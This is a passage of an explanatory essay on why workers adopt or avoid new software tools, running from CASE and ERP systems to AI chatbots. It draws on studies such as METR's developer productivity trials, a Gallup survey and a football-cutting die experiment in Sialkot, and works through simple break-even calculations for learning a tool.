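Kemerer's explanation is that performance dips while people learn a new tool. Earlier research at more than 60 sites had found that the first projects with a new technology usually go worse than projects done the old way. Performance then recovers, passes the old level and eventually flattens out. Managers expect no change at first and then a rise, so they take the dip for failure, and some abandon the tool before it can improve performance.

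Kemerer found no agreement on how long productivity dips after the adoption of computer-aided software engineering (CASE) tools. One consultancy's model predicted a return to the old level in about six months. Another's predicted more than a year, or more than two years with a mix of products from different vendors. In a survey, more than a third of lower CASE users claimed to be fully proficient after one or two months. A trade newsletter told managers to expect half of normal productivity for six months, normal productivity for the next six, and 30% to 50% above normal after that.

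Under the newsletter's forecast, a team loses three months' worth of output in the first half-year. It would need six to ten months at the higher rate to make up the loss, so it would break even 18 to 22 months after starting, even if the tool were free. A manager who reviewed the tool after one year would find that the team had produced nine months' worth of output while being paid for twelve.

One reason the estimates conflict may be that they measure the dip in months, when people learn by completing projects. On a classic 80% learning curve, each doubling of the number of units produced cuts the cost of a unit to 80% of what it was. The cost of unit n is then the cost of the first unit multiplied by n^−0.322. Suppose that the first project with a new tool costs 30% more than the old method:

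| Project | Cost (old method = 1) | Total cost so far | Total by the old method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.30 | 1.30 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.04 | 2.34 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.91 | 3.25 | 3 |
| 4 | 0.83 | 4.08 | 4 |
| 5 | 0.77 | 4.86 | 5 |

The tool beats the old method from the third project on, and the firm is ahead overall after the fifth. That takes five months for a team that finishes a small project every month, and five years for a team that builds one large system a year.

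Learning curves describe real software projects only roughly. Kemerer points out that researchers developed them for repetitive manual work such as building aircraft, while software projects differ from each other. A firm can also lose what it has learned if it moves people to other work between projects or stops using the tool for a while.

When Kemerer wrote, nobody had published data on the learning curve for CASE tools, so an early dip in productivity was a plausible but untested explanation for why firms abandoned them. A firm that drops a good tool during the dip looks the same from outside as a firm that drops a bad one, and the vendor of a bad tool can always tell customers to be patient. Comparing later projects with the first ones, ideally with the same people and similar work, helps distinguish the two cases. If the third project goes no better than the first, the dip is no longer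 a good explanation for the poor results.

### Did CASE tools help the teams that used them?

Guinan, Cooprider and Sawyer, in *The effective use of automated application development tools* (1997), followed more than 100 software projects at 15 Fortune 500 companies over four years. Their results cover the 57 projects that the companies completed and put into use. They recorded how managers rated each project, how satisfied its users were, how late it was, and its labour cost per function point (a standard unit for how much a piece of software does).

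CASE (computer-aided software engineering) tools had no direct effect on user satisfaction or labour cost, and teams that made greater use of lower CASE tools were more likely to miss their deadlines. Use also fell between the design and building stages, although lower CASE tools are meant to help with building. Guinan and colleagues suggest that teams may have found the tools inadequate.

The study's introduction reports a 50% performance improvement for teams that made heavy use of both CASE tools and structured methods, which are set procedures for analysing and designing a system. That figure seems to be a misreading of the results. Among these teams, use of the tools and methods accounted for 51% of the variation in managers' ratings. Ratings could track use that closely and still be only slightly higher for the heaviest users. The same factors accounted for 58% of the variation in lateness,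 and heavier use went with later delivery.

The more believable finding is that the tools seemed to help teams whose work was already well organised and to add to the confusion in the others. Even this rests partly on trends, since the results for teams that used few structured methods were not statistically significant.

Developers got less than two days of training on the tools on average, often months before they used them, and mostly from vendors who taught the product's features. Teams with more of this training used the tools more and had more satisfied users, but they finished later and got lower ratings from managers. Teams that also had general training in software development and project management finished closer to schedule and still had more satisfied users.

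Some of the resistance came from developers. Teams that wrote better design documents used computer-aided software engineering (CASE) tools less, and many developers said in interviews that the hype had made them less willing to use the tools, even if they expected the tools to improve their work. Closely coordinated teams also used them less, perhaps because many of the tools were designed for developers working alone.

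Developers also had little chance to see the benefits. Users might be more satisfied with a system six months after it went live, but by then its developers would mainly remember missing their deadline. This matters because perceived usefulness, which is central to the best-known theory of why people accept software, concerns a person's own work. Calling these developers unwilling to learn would be unfair when the tool made their part of the job harder.

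### Enterprise resource planning

Enterprise resource planning (ERP) systems put a company's orders, stock, production, accounts and payroll into one shared database. Employees have much less choice about using them than about using CASE tools. Once a firm has moved its order processing to the new system, a clerk who prefers the old one cannot easily keep using it.

ERP and similar systems have disappointed many buyers. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *When Too Much IT Knowledge Is a Dangerous Thing*, studies have found that new systems fall short in 30% to 75% of cases. The range is wide partly because the studies define failure differently, from disappointed expectations to no measurable financial gain. Where employees had to use the system, reluctance to log in cannot be the main reason it failed.

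Firms can take years to start using an ERP system after buying it. Scientific-Atlanta, a maker of broadband equipment, decided to buy one in 1992, bought it in December 1994 and had the full system running in January 1997. Aral, Brynjolfsson and Wu (2006), in *Which Came First, IT or Productivity?*, used this delay to test whether ERP systems improve performance or whether successful firms simply have more money for software. Their data came from one vendor's sales database, which recorded when 623 large US firms bought their systems and when they started running the business on them.

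Aral and colleagues found no correlation between buying an ERP system and firm performance, but a positive one between going live and performance. They conclude that using the systems causes the gains. This is good evidence against the idea that rich firms just buy more software, because those firms would already have been doing well when they bought. But it doesn't rule out the possibility that well-managed firms are more likely both to finish a difficult installation and to perform well for other reasons.

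Firms usually bought software for managing suppliers and customers after ERP. Unlike with ERP, performance was correlated with both buying this software and going live with it, which suggests that firms that had benefited from ERP went on to buy more. A vendor's repeat customers therefore make its software look more beneficial than it is, because firms that gained nothing from the first system are less likely to buy a second.

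Performance usually gets worse for a while after new business software goes live. A study by McAfee of one high-tech manufacturer, which Aral and colleagues describe, found that deliveries became slower and less punctual immediately after the firm adopted ERP, then improved significantly after several months. Hitt, Wu and Zhou (2002) used data on many firms and found a similar slowdown in productivity shortly after installation, although ERP buyers did better overall than other firms on a wide range of financial measures. The slowdown is consistent with the gains after going live if it is short compared with the years of use that follow.

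Even firms that install a system successfully may not make it part of their routine. *Technology Evaluation and Imitation* (Lai, Lai and Lowry, 2016) studied ERP in Chinese firms and separated adoption from assimilation into routine use, because many firms adopt a system without assimilating it and never get the full benefit. The study tested whether firms were copying others or judging the technology on its merits, and found that both affected adoption and assimilation. The influence of other firms therefore continues after the purchase.

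### Is use the missing link?

If software only improves results when people use it, studies that compare spending with results will miss the effect. Devaraj and Kohli (2003) tested this in *Performance Impacts of Information Technology*, using three years of monthly data from eight hospitals in one US health system. All eight already had a decision support system, which lets managers and clinicians compare treatments, costs and insurance contracts, so they examined whether results depended on how much each hospital used it.

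A hospital study measured software use in three ways: the number of reports people ran, the computer time this took and the number of records each report drew on. After controlling for outside factors, more use was associated with higher revenue and better quality, including fewer deaths. The effect came after a delay, so a study that looked only at the same month could have missed it. INFORMS's *Judging Performance Impact of IT* (2003), a press release from the study's publisher, quotes an estimate by Kohli, one of the researchers, that running and using ten more reports a month could raise revenue by over $140 per patient.

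Ordering managers to run ten more reports would probably not have the same effect, because they presumably ran the original ones to answer a question. Kohli also warned that staff had to act on the analysis for the hospital to gain anything. Revenue per patient is not the same as realised value, since it leaves out costs and can rise because a hospital has negotiated better terms with insurers. An employer with AI licences could still use the study's method, which was to measure use from the system's own records and look for results months later.

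### What carries over to AI tools?

Chat tools need very little installation. Mithani and Ravichandran note that a firm can deploy an off-the-shelf product immediately if it needs no customisation, and a browser chatbot comes close to this. An employee can also benefit from a chatbot even if nobody else uses it, whereas an ERP system is of little use if the warehouse doesn't enter its stock. Increasing returns to adoption are therefore probably a weaker cause of unused AI licences than of unused CASE tools.

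The knowledge barrier remains, but much of it has moved from the IT department to the individual employee. An order clerk using an ERP system knows which screen to open, but an accountant using a chat tool starts with an empty box and has to find out which of her tasks it does well, how to describe them and how to check the answers. What she learns may be of little use to the lawyer in the next office. A short course on the product's features would not teach the accountant how to do this, just as the vendors' classes did not teach developers how to fit CASE tools into their methods.

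What a worker learns about a tool can go out of date. Kemerer expected new versions of CASE tools to help some users and confuse others, and AI vendors now release new models every few months. Someone who gave up on a chatbot two years ago because it got her figures wrong may be avoiding a problem that has since become much smaller.

The learning dip is probably smaller for chat tools, but users can more easily quit before getting through it. A developer on a year-long CASE project had to work through the dip. An employee who gets a bad answer from a chatbot loses ten minutes, can go back to her old method the same day, and faces little pressure to try again. This may partly explain why some of the occasional AI users whom Makridis followed had given up by the next survey.

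A chat tool also has no go-live date, so an employer has no obvious before and after to compare. The employer can instead give licences to some teams a few months earlier than others, preferably choosing the first teams at random, and compare their work in the meantime. Starting with volunteers would mostly show how the tool works for enthusiasts, a problem Kemerer also saw in pilot projects for CASE tools.

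AI agents that process orders or invoices inside a company's systems are much more like ERP software than chatbots. Someone has to connect them to the company's data, decide what they may do without approval, and change the procedures around them. Firms that buy these agents can expect a long delay before using them, and work will probably get worse for a while after the switch.

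## What makes an employee decide that an AI tool is worth learning?

Employees have to do most of the learning themselves with a chatbot, and they can easily give up after one poor answer. Whether they continue depends on what they expect to gain, which they have to judge before they know much about the tool.

### Paying first and finding out later

People find out how useful an AI tool is to them mainly by using it, but they have to spend time learning it first. Suppose an employee needs 10 hours to learn a tool that will save her 1 hour a week for 26 weeks if it suits her work, and nothing if it doesn't. If she thinks it has a 30% chance of suiting her work, she expects to save 0.3 × 26 = 7.8 hours, which is less than the 10 hours she would spend, so she doesn't try it. A colleague who puts the chance at 60% expects to save 15.6 hours and goes ahead. An employee would expect to break even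 if she put the chance at 10 ÷ 26, or about 38%.

Two employees may be equally willing to learn and differ only in what they believe about an AI tool. The one who is too optimistic will try it and find out within weeks that she was wrong, but the one who is too pessimistic will stay away and won't find out unless somebody shows her. This may be part of why neighbours were so important in persuading Iowa farmers to plant hybrid corn.

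Most tools give some sign of their value before the tenth hour. Suppose an employee can tell within two hours whether a tool is useful, and stops if it isn't. If she thinks there is a 30% chance that the tool is useful, she spends 2 hours for certain and the other 8 only if it proves useful. That makes 4.4 hours on average, against an average of 7.8 hours saved. Trying the tool is now worthwhile for anyone who puts the chance above about 11%.

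First impressions can mislead, though, especially with a tool that starts from an empty text box. A useful tool can look useless in the first two hours because the employee asked it the wrong things. If that happens in half of all trials of useful tools, her expected gain from trying the tool falls from 3.4 hours to 0.7. After a bad trial, she would put the chance that the tool is useful at about 18%, so giving up would be sensible. But roughly one in six people who give up would have saved 26 hours with the tool.

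The result also depends on how long the learning stays useful. If a new version made the colleague's skills obsolete after 13 weeks, she would expect to save only 7.8 hours despite her 60% belief, and she would not learn the tool either. The example also assumes the employee values the saved hour, which depends on what her employer does with it. It leaves out people who think using AI is wrong.

### Perceived usefulness and ease of use

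Fred Davis's technology acceptance model of 1989, the best-known theory of why people accept software, includes much the same factors. Perceived usefulness is how far a person believes that a tool would improve their work, and perceived ease of use is how far they believe that using it would take little effort. In the example, the 30% or 60% belief roughly corresponds to usefulness, and the 10 hours of learning to ease of use. According to the model, both beliefs make a person more likely to intend to use the tool, and that intention leads to use. Perceived ease of use also raises perceived usefulness, because people get more out of a tool that is easy to operate.

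Researchers measure these beliefs by asking people how far they agree with statements. *Persona Migration and Expectation Recalibration in Generative AI Adoption* (Shoghli, Banani Ardecani and Mohamadi Hezaveh, 2026) used four statements for each belief, rated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and averaged the ratings. One statement about usefulness was "Using Microsoft 365 Copilot will improve my job performance." One about ease of use was "Learning to operate Microsoft 365 Copilot will be easy for me."

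In Davis's original studies, perceived usefulness correlated at 0.63 with how much people said they used a program, and at 0.85 with how much they predicted they would use another one in future. The correlations for ease of use were lower, at 0.45 and 0.59. People will put up with an awkward program if it does something they need, but ease of use alone gives them little reason to use a program.

In 2003, Viswanath Venkatesh, Davis and two colleagues merged this model with seven rivals into the unified theory of acceptance and use of technology (UTAUT). It keeps usefulness and ease of use under new names and adds social influence (whether people who matter to the employee think she should use the tool) and facilitating conditions (such as technical help and a fit with the systems she already uses). The effects vary with age, gender, experience and whether use is voluntary. The theory accounted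 for about 70% of the variation in people's intentions to use a system, which is very high for a theory of behaviour.

Much of that success is in predicting what people say they will do. When someone rates a program as useful and predicts in the same questionnaire that she will use it, both answers partly measure the same attitude. Self-reported use has a similar problem, because people who like a tool may remember using it more than they did. Devaraj and Kohli's hospital study applied a stricter test by taking use from the system's own records. The finding that people use what they find useful is also not very surprising. An employer needs to know why one accountant finds a chatbot useful and the accountant at the next desk doesn't, and the original model does little to explain that difference.

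Both theories also date from a time when software gave the same output every time. A chatbot can give a good answer one day and a wrong one the next, so part of the effort of using it goes into checking. Costa, Aparício and Aparício (2026), in *Democratizing Generative AI for Sustainable Competitive Advantage*, therefore add a third factor, AI literacy, which includes the ability to judge the output and to know when to verify it. They leave this proposal for others to test. It seems reasonable, because an employee who can't tell good answers from bad ones can't tell whether the tool is useful.

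### What the holdouts say

In a February 2026 survey of 23,717 US employees, Gallup asked why people don't use AI. Kemp reported the answers of those whose organisations make AI tools available, so lack of access does not explain why these people rarely or never used AI. The survey separated those who never used it from those who used it infrequently.

| Reason for not using AI, or not using it more | Non-users | Infrequent users |
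| --- | --- | --- |
| Prefer to keep working the way they do now | 46% | 36% |
| Concerned about data privacy, security or compliance | 43% | 38% |
| Ethically opposed to using AI | 43% | 25% |
| Do not believe AI can help with their work | 39% | 22% |

Non-users most often say they prefer their current way of working. This could equally reflect unwillingness to learn or a judgment that an uncertain saving doesn't justify 10 hours of learning. Infrequent users give this reason nearly as often, so it distinguishes the two groups less than ethical opposition and doubts about usefulness do. Kemp concludes that those two concerns are the biggest barriers to starting.

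The 39% of non-users who see no use for AI in their work may be right, and Kemp notes that this pattern fits with measures of which occupations AI is likely to affect. But the other 61% did not give this reason. The four percentages add up to 171%, so the average non-user gave at least 1.7 reasons, and an employer who deals with one objection will often face another. The ethical objection is particularly hard to deal with, because showing that the tool saves an hour a week won't persuade someone who thinks she shouldn't be using it.

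The reasons employees give for not using an AI tool are also imperfect evidence. An employee who has never tried one may cite concerns about data security because they sound more respectable than not having got round to it.

Gallup also found large differences in AI use between employees who saw their workplace as supportive and those who did not. The table shows the share of each group who were regular users.

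| Statement about the workplace | Strongly agree | Do not strongly agree |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI integrates well with the systems and processes I use | 88% | 55% |
| My manager actively supports the use of AI | 78% | 44% |
| My organisation supports experimenting with AI | 72% | 44% |
| My organisation has clear AI policies | 68% | 47% |

These four conditions resemble the social influence and facilitating conditions in UTAUT. Kemp says manager support and fit with existing work play a critical role in employees' decisions to use AI. The survey can't establish that, because it measured everything at one time.

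Using a tool often could also be what leads employees to report that it integrates well and that their manager supports it. A regular user has had time to work out how the tool fits with her spreadsheets and email, while someone who has never opened it has little basis for strongly agreeing that it integrates well. A manager may also become supportive because the team is already getting results. Alternatively, the type of work may explain both support and use. Text tools suit marketing, so a marketing manager and her staff are both likely to want them, while a warehouse manager and staff may have little use for them. Leaders, who have the most desk work and probably the most say over policy, were the most frequent users in the same survey.

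Some of the link may also come from how people answer surveys. Employees with strong manager support were 9.3 times as likely to strongly agree that AI had transformed how work gets done in their organisation, but some people readily tick "strongly agree" whatever the statement, and this alone would produce a link between any two such answers. An employer would learn much more by coaching a randomly chosen half of its managers to support AI and comparing use in their teams with use in the others.

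### Are motivated workers the first to start?

More motivated workers seem more likely to take up AI. In *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, Suh and Oh (2026) surveyed 5,512 Korean workers in May and June 2025, weighting the sample to represent the country's workforce. Of these workers, 51.8% had used generative AI for their work, and 37.4% had done so in the past week. Workers who scored one unit higher on work motivation were six percentage points more likely to have adopted AI than others of similar age, education, income, occupation, industry and firm size.

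Other characteristics made a bigger difference. Workers in their twenties were about 32 percentage points more likely to have adopted AI than otherwise similar workers in their fifties, and those with a four-year degree were about 13 points more likely than those who had only finished high school. Each additional 10 hours in the working week added about two points. This fits the learning example, because people who work longer hours have more time to benefit from a useful tool. Income made no detectable difference once Suh and Oh controlled for the other factors.

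Suh and Oh suggest that early adopters are often people looking for ways to get more done. But the survey measured motivation and adoption at the same time, so it is also possible that using an AI tool makes work more enjoyable and so raises motivation. Even if employees who are already motivated are more likely to start using AI tools, nobody has tested whether a firm could raise adoption by raising motivation.

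Once people were using AI, motivation mattered less. More motivated users reported saving somewhat more time, but the difference was only marginally significant. Age had no detectable effect on time saved. However, the older users in the survey had chosen to try AI and may have had better reasons to than their colleagues, so older workers who hold back might not gain as much if they started.

The holdouts also have some reason for doubt. About half of the active users reported almost no change in the time their work took. A 50% chance of saving time would still justify spending 10 hours on learning, but for an employee with reason to think her job is less suitable than average, the chance could easily be below the 38% she needs.

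### What happens to opinions after people use the tool?

In 2025, North Carolina's transport department tested Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into Word, Outlook, Excel and similar programs, with about 175 of its roughly 11,000 employees. Participants answered a survey and took a one- to two-hour course before getting access. They then used Copilot for eight weeks, with weekly training, office hours and rules against unsupervised use for risky tasks. Shoghli and colleagues compared 124 people's answers from before the course with their answers in the final week.

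Average perceived usefulness fell from 3.85 to 3.62 on the five-point scale, a statistically significant drop. Ease of use, trust and the intention to use Copilot all rose slightly, but not significantly. The acceptance model does not easily explain why people found the tool less useful but still intended to use it about as much as before. One explanation is that the first rating was a guess, since 81% of participants had little or no experience with Copilot and their early scores probably reflected what they had heard about AI in general. Shoghli and colleagues also draw on the expectation-confirmation model, in which people judge a tool after use against what they had expected of it, so a participant can be mildly disappointed and still find the tool worth keeping.

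Shoghli and colleagues also sorted people into three groups by their first answers. Of the 35 sceptics, 14 moved up to the cautiously positive group. Of the 19 champions, 11 dropped to the cautiously positive group and 2 became sceptics. Some of this movement toward the middle would have happened anyway, because people who give unusually high or low answers on one day are likely to give more ordinary ones eight weeks later. Without a comparison group that didn't get Copilot, it is hard to say how much came from using it.

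The average scores are less encouraging than the number of converts suggests. The initial sceptics' average rating for usefulness was 3.05 both before and after the pilot, because increases among some cancelled out decreases among the rest. They did come to find Copilot easier to use and somewhat more trustworthy. The champions' usefulness rating fell from 4.75 to 3.95, which accounts for most of the convergence on usefulness. A trial with plenty of support persuaded some sceptics that they had been too pessimistic, but left most of them as doubtful as before.

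Participants also became choosier about tasks. Among the 103 people whose opinions stayed level or improved, 86% had expected to use Copilot for summarising and 93% did. 71% had expected to use it for charts and data, but only 44% did, and for presentations the share fell from 62% to 34%. Several participants complained about Copilot's performance in Excel. Someone who first tried it on a spreadsheet could reasonably have decided that it was useless, while a colleague who started with meeting notes would have found it useful.

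Worries about accuracy and privacy fell by 30 percentage points or more in this group, which suggests that clear rules and some practice can settle the privacy concerns many of Gallup's holdouts cite. The share worried about jobs and skills rose from 20% to 43%. Among the 21 people whose opinions had declined, it rose from 5% to 48%, although this is a change from one person to ten.

By contrast, opinions of Copilot improved at the Fraunhofer Society, a large German research organisation. Schmidt, Petzolt and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Knowledge Work*, surveyed employees who had received licences in May 2024. On a scale from −3 to +3, scientists rated its usefulness at 0.42 in late 2024 and 1.09 in spring 2025, and they also came to find it easier to use. Administrative staff's usefulness rating rose from 0.94 to 1.35, but this increase was not statistically significant. Both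 groups thought Copilot most helpful for finding information, analysis and writing text, and of little help for networking.

Schmidt and colleagues think the scientists learned where Copilot was useful and made it part of their routine. This is plausible, but the two surveys mostly reached different people. Of the 550 licence holders, 106 answered the first and 90 the second, and people who had given up on Copilot had little reason to respond. Microsoft also updated Copilot eight times between the surveys, so the tool itself may have improved.

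The two studies do not necessarily conflict. The North Carolina surveys compare expectations with the first eight weeks of use, while the first Fraunhofer survey came about six months after employees got their licences. Early disappointment followed by slow improvement would fit both studies and resemble the learning dip that Kemerer described for software development tools. But neither study followed the same people through both stages, and a transport department differs from a research institute in many other ways.

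### Missing context

A tool's usefulness depends partly on how much the employee has to explain to it. Moss, Watkins and colleagues (2026), in *Context Collapse*, interviewed 15 professionals, including a radiologist, an accountant and an animator, about how they used generative AI at work. Most demonstrated this use or shared their screens. Their main frustration was that the tools lacked context a colleague would take for granted, or mixed up one context with another.

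A radiologist asked an AI tool for possible diagnoses for a middle-aged man and got childhood diseases. A research analyst wanted a list of Canadian doctors who had worked in nuclear medicine, and the results included physicists because they had "Dr" in front of their names. A biologist once told ChatGPT that one technique was best for an experiment, and it kept recommending that technique when he asked for new ideas.

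Moss and colleagues contrast this with AI companies' main approach to the problem, which is to give the model more documents, past conversations and other data. More data can make the relevant part harder to find, and it goes out of date. It may also leave out what matters, such as whether a summary is for the patient or for another doctor.

The professionals did much of the work themselves. They kept separate conversations for separate projects, told the tool who the reader was, and gave it tasks with many acceptable answers, such as brainstorming. The research analyst asked for eight-sentence summaries and cut them down to the two or three sentences he needed. These techniques aren't difficult, but people have to discover them, and using them takes time every week.

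This changes the calculation in the learning example. If supplying context takes 15 minutes out of every hour saved, the useful tool saves 19.5 hours over 26 weeks instead of 26, and the break-even belief rises from 38% to 51%. An employee could then have the skills and motivation to use AI and still be right not to use it until her employer connected it to the files she works with.

Moss and colleagues chose these 15 people from 235 applicants partly because they used AI often. The interviews are therefore good evidence of what regular users put up with, but we can't use them to estimate how many people the same problems drive away.

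### Can users tell whether a tool helps them?

An experiment with software developers suggests that employees who have tried an AI tool don't always know whether it helps, although the discussion so far has assumed that they do. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment, which METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran between February and June 2025. The 16 developers had worked on their software projects for five years on average. They listed 246 real tasks, which took about two hours each, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then decided at random whether the developer could use AI on each task.

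The tasks took the developers 19% longer when they could use AI. They had forecast that it would cut their time by 24%, and after the experiment they still estimated that it had cut it by 20%. Experts' forecasts were even less accurate, with economists predicting a 39% saving and machine learning specialists 38%.

The developers' forecasts for individual tasks correlated fairly well with how long the tasks took (about 0.6, with or without AI), but the developers misjudged the effect of AI, even after many hours of using it. One likely reason is that nobody does the same task twice, so a developer who finishes in two hours with AI never sees how long it would have taken without it. Screen recordings showed that when using AI, developers spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, checking the output and waiting. Some said that working with AI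 took less effort, which may have made the work seem faster than it was.

The researchers also found no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of using Cursor, the main AI coding tool in the trial. This fits poorly with the learning example, in which 10 hours are enough. The benefit may take much longer to appear, or the tools available at the time may have had little to offer on these tasks.

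The slowdown finding is out of date. The developers used models from early 2025 on large, old projects that they knew very well, and Becker and colleagues warned against generalising from the result. METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, including 10 of the original 16. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) reported in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that the results were unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI.

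Some developers declined to take part in METR's (2026) experiment, even at $50 an hour for work of their own choosing. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had withheld tasks they did not want to do without AI, and one finished none of the tasks that had to be done without it. These are probably the people and tasks that AI helps most, so the experiment is likely to understate AI's benefit. METR estimated that tasks took 18% less time with AI for returning developers and 4% less for new ones, though both uncertainty ranges include no effect. METR thinks it likely that AI was speeding developers up more by early 2026 than a year earlier, but its data are only weak evidence of how much.

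An employee who refuses paid work to keep a tool gives stronger evidence of finding it useful than one who rates it highly on a five-point scale, but neither shows that the tool is as useful as the employee believes. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026 about how much more value they produced and how much faster they worked because of AI. The typical answer was 1.4 to 2 times the value, depending on the wording, and 3 times the speed.

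The two answers can differ because AI can speed up work that hardly matters. A researcher might build an interactive chart in one hour instead of ten, but she might never have bothered with it before AI made it quick to build. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, so the sample was far from random. METR's own staff gave lower estimates than any other group, which METR tentatively attributes to their knowing how far off such estimates have been. The researchers were able to look at the public work of two people who claimed a tenfold gain or more, and thought both had overstated it.

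A firm can have enthusiastic regular users of an AI tool and still gain no value from it, because people who like a tool are not reliable judges of what it saves. METR's trials are not evidence about people who have never started using AI, so they don't show that holdouts also overrate it. If anything, those who gave up on an older model may underrate the current ones. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants did the same programming task with one of two randomly assigned Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what the others achieved in eight.

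That design works because nobody has to give up AI, but it only compares two tools, so it cannot show whether either is worth learning. An employee who wants to know can run a small version of the 2025 trial on her own work. An accountant with 20 similar reconciliations a month could toss a coin before each one to decide whether to use AI, and write down how long it took, including the checking. She would have to toss the coin even for the tedious ones, because the temptation to exempt such tasks spoiled METR's second experiment.

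## When do employees have reason to hold back?

Suppose an accountant times her work and finds that AI saves her an hour a week. Whether she benefits depends on who gets that hour. In the learning example, she and her colleague kept all the time they saved. The colleague saw a 60% chance of saving 26 hours, so it made sense for him or her to spend 10 hours learning the tool. If the employer takes half of the savings by adding tasks or bringing deadlines forward, the colleague expects to get back only 0.6 × 13 = 7.8 hours for those 10 and is better off not learning the tool. To break even, the colleague would have to see a 77% chance of saving the 26 hours, up from 38%.

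A short trial also helps less. Someone who can tell after two hours whether the tool is useful needed only an 11% chance of success before, and now needs 40%. If the employer takes more than 16 of the 26 hours, even an employee who is certain the tool works loses by learning it.

Employers are entitled to use the time they pay for, but employees have reason to hold back when they bear the burden of learning to use AI tools and the employer gets most of the gain. If employees can learn during working hours, with a lighter workload while they do so, the employer shares that burden and much of the reason to hold back disappears.

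### A cutting die that saved money

The best evidence that such a conflict can stop a good technology comes from Sialkot, a city in Pakistan that makes 30 million footballs a year. Atkin, Chaudhry and colleagues (2017) found it almost by accident, as they report in *Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption*. A standard football is made of hexagonal and pentagonal panels, which a cutter stamps out of sheets of artificial leather with a metal die. Pentagons don't fit together without gaps, and the usual die wasted 20% to 24% of each sheet. The researchers designed a die that packed the pentagons more tightly, producing at least 272 of the common size from a sheet instead of about 250.

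This lowered the total cost of a ball by about 1%, which matters in an industry with profit margins of around 8%. On cautious assumptions, the median firm would save $413 a month and recover the cost of switching in 43 days.

In May 2012, the researchers gave the die and a 30-minute demonstration to 35 randomly chosen firms. Another 18 firms got $300 in cash, the value of the die, and 79 got nothing. The researchers expected the 35 firms to adopt the die quickly and planned to study how the idea spread to the others. But 15 months later, only five of the 35 had made more than 1,000 balls with it, the researchers' test of adoption.

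One of the 79 firms that got nothing had also adopted the die. This firm, one of the largest in the city, eventually bought 40 of them, which is hard to explain if they didn't work. It paid its cutters a monthly salary with a performance bonus, whereas more than 90% of firms paid a piece rate, a fixed sum for each piece of work.

A cutter on a piece rate had good reason to dislike the new die. It saved leather, but the owner kept the saving, and the cutter had to place the die more carefully. In later tests, cutters took 27% longer per sheet of pentagons than was typical with the old die. Pentagons account for about a third of cutting time, so a cutter would work roughly 9% longer for the same pay, and he could reasonably fear a larger slowdown while he was learning.

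The owner could easily have compensated the cutter. Cutters' wages are less than 1% of the cost of a ball, so even if cutting pentagons took twice as long, paying for the extra time would add only about 0.15% to the median firm's costs, while the saving on materials was 0.98%.

Few owners did so. When the researchers asked 18 firms why they had not adopted the die, 10 gave their cutters' unwillingness as the main reason. Some cutters also misled their employers. One owner thought the die produced only two to four extra pentagons per sheet. His cutter privately told the research team that he could get 10 to 12, but said two to four when the owner asked him in front of the team. The owner told him to cut a sheet on the spot, he got 275 pentagons, and the firm adopted the die.

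### Why did owners believe their cutters?

The owners must have known that the cutters had their own interests. Atkin and colleagues use a model to explain why the owners listened to them anyway. In the model, the owner hears about a new tool, but only the cutter can tell what kind of tool it is.

| What the new tool does | Best for the owner | Best for a cutter on a piece rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
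| Slows cutting and saves nothing | Reject | Reject |
| Slows cutting but lowers total cost | Adopt | Reject |
| Speeds up cutting | Adopt | Adopt |

The cutter's advice serves the owner well except when a tool is slower but cheaper. An owner with no better information may do well to follow it in general, even though this means missing out on tools like the new die. The owner could avoid this by promising a higher piece rate if a tool turns out to lower costs, because the cutter would then want to recommend it. But other workers might ask for higher rates too, and an owner who rarely sees such a tool may not think it worth changing the firm's pay system.

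A manager deciding whether to renew AI licences also depends on what her staff tell her. They may say the tool is no use for their work because that is true, or because it saves the firm money but makes their own day worse, for example by turning a writing job into a checking job.

### A bonus of a month's pay

To test their explanation, Atkin and colleagues ran a second experiment in September 2013 with the 31 of the original 35 firms that were still making footballs. They reminded every firm about the die and offered another demonstration. At 15 randomly chosen firms, they also explained the conflict of interest to the owner and offered one-off bonuses of $150 to one cutter and $120 to one printer, each about a month's earnings. They included printers because printers had to adjust their work slightly too. To get the full bonus, a worker had to show the owner within a month that he could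 use the new die well.

Each group had 13 firms that had not yet adopted the die. In the bonus group, eight of these firms accepted the offer and five adopted the die within six months. In the comparison group, none adopted it in that time, although one did in the following six months. At one firm, the cutter turned the bonus down because the owner would not pay him for the extra panels, and $150 was not worth "all the tensions in future".

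The researchers considered several rival explanations. The original 35 firms knew about the die, because the team had given it to them. The cost of switching, which the bonus could have covered, was too low to explain both why so few firms adopted the die at first and why so many did after the bonus. A reminder that the die existed cannot explain the effect either, because the comparison group also got one. However, owners in the bonus group also heard why their cutters might object and saw one of them use the die, so some of the effect may come from what the owners learned. That would still fit the idea that cutters had been keeping this information from them.

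The sample is very small. If the bonus had no effect and the same five firms would have adopted anyway, there would be about a 2% chance that all five were in the bonus group. With only three adopters, all in the bonus group, the chance would be 11%, so the finding depends on a couple of firms. Atkin and colleagues found a significant effect using tests suited to small samples, but about a year after the bonus the estimate had fallen from 32 to 27 percentage points and was only marginally significant.

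Office work also differs from cutting leather because most people who use chatbots earn a salary, so they do not lose pay while they learn. The new die also needed more labour, whereas AI is usually expected to need less. A salaried employee therefore has less to fear from being slowed down by AI than from her employer's response if it speeds her up.

### The ratchet effect

Workers sometimes hide productivity gains because they expect their employer to respond by raising targets or cutting pay rates. Economists call this the ratchet effect because targets rise easily but rarely fall. Atkin and colleagues trace the idea back to Frederick Taylor, the engineer who promoted "scientific management" from the 1890s, and to studies of factory workers by Mathewson in 1931 and Roy in 1952. They describe workers on piece rates who hid how fast they could work or better methods they had discovered.

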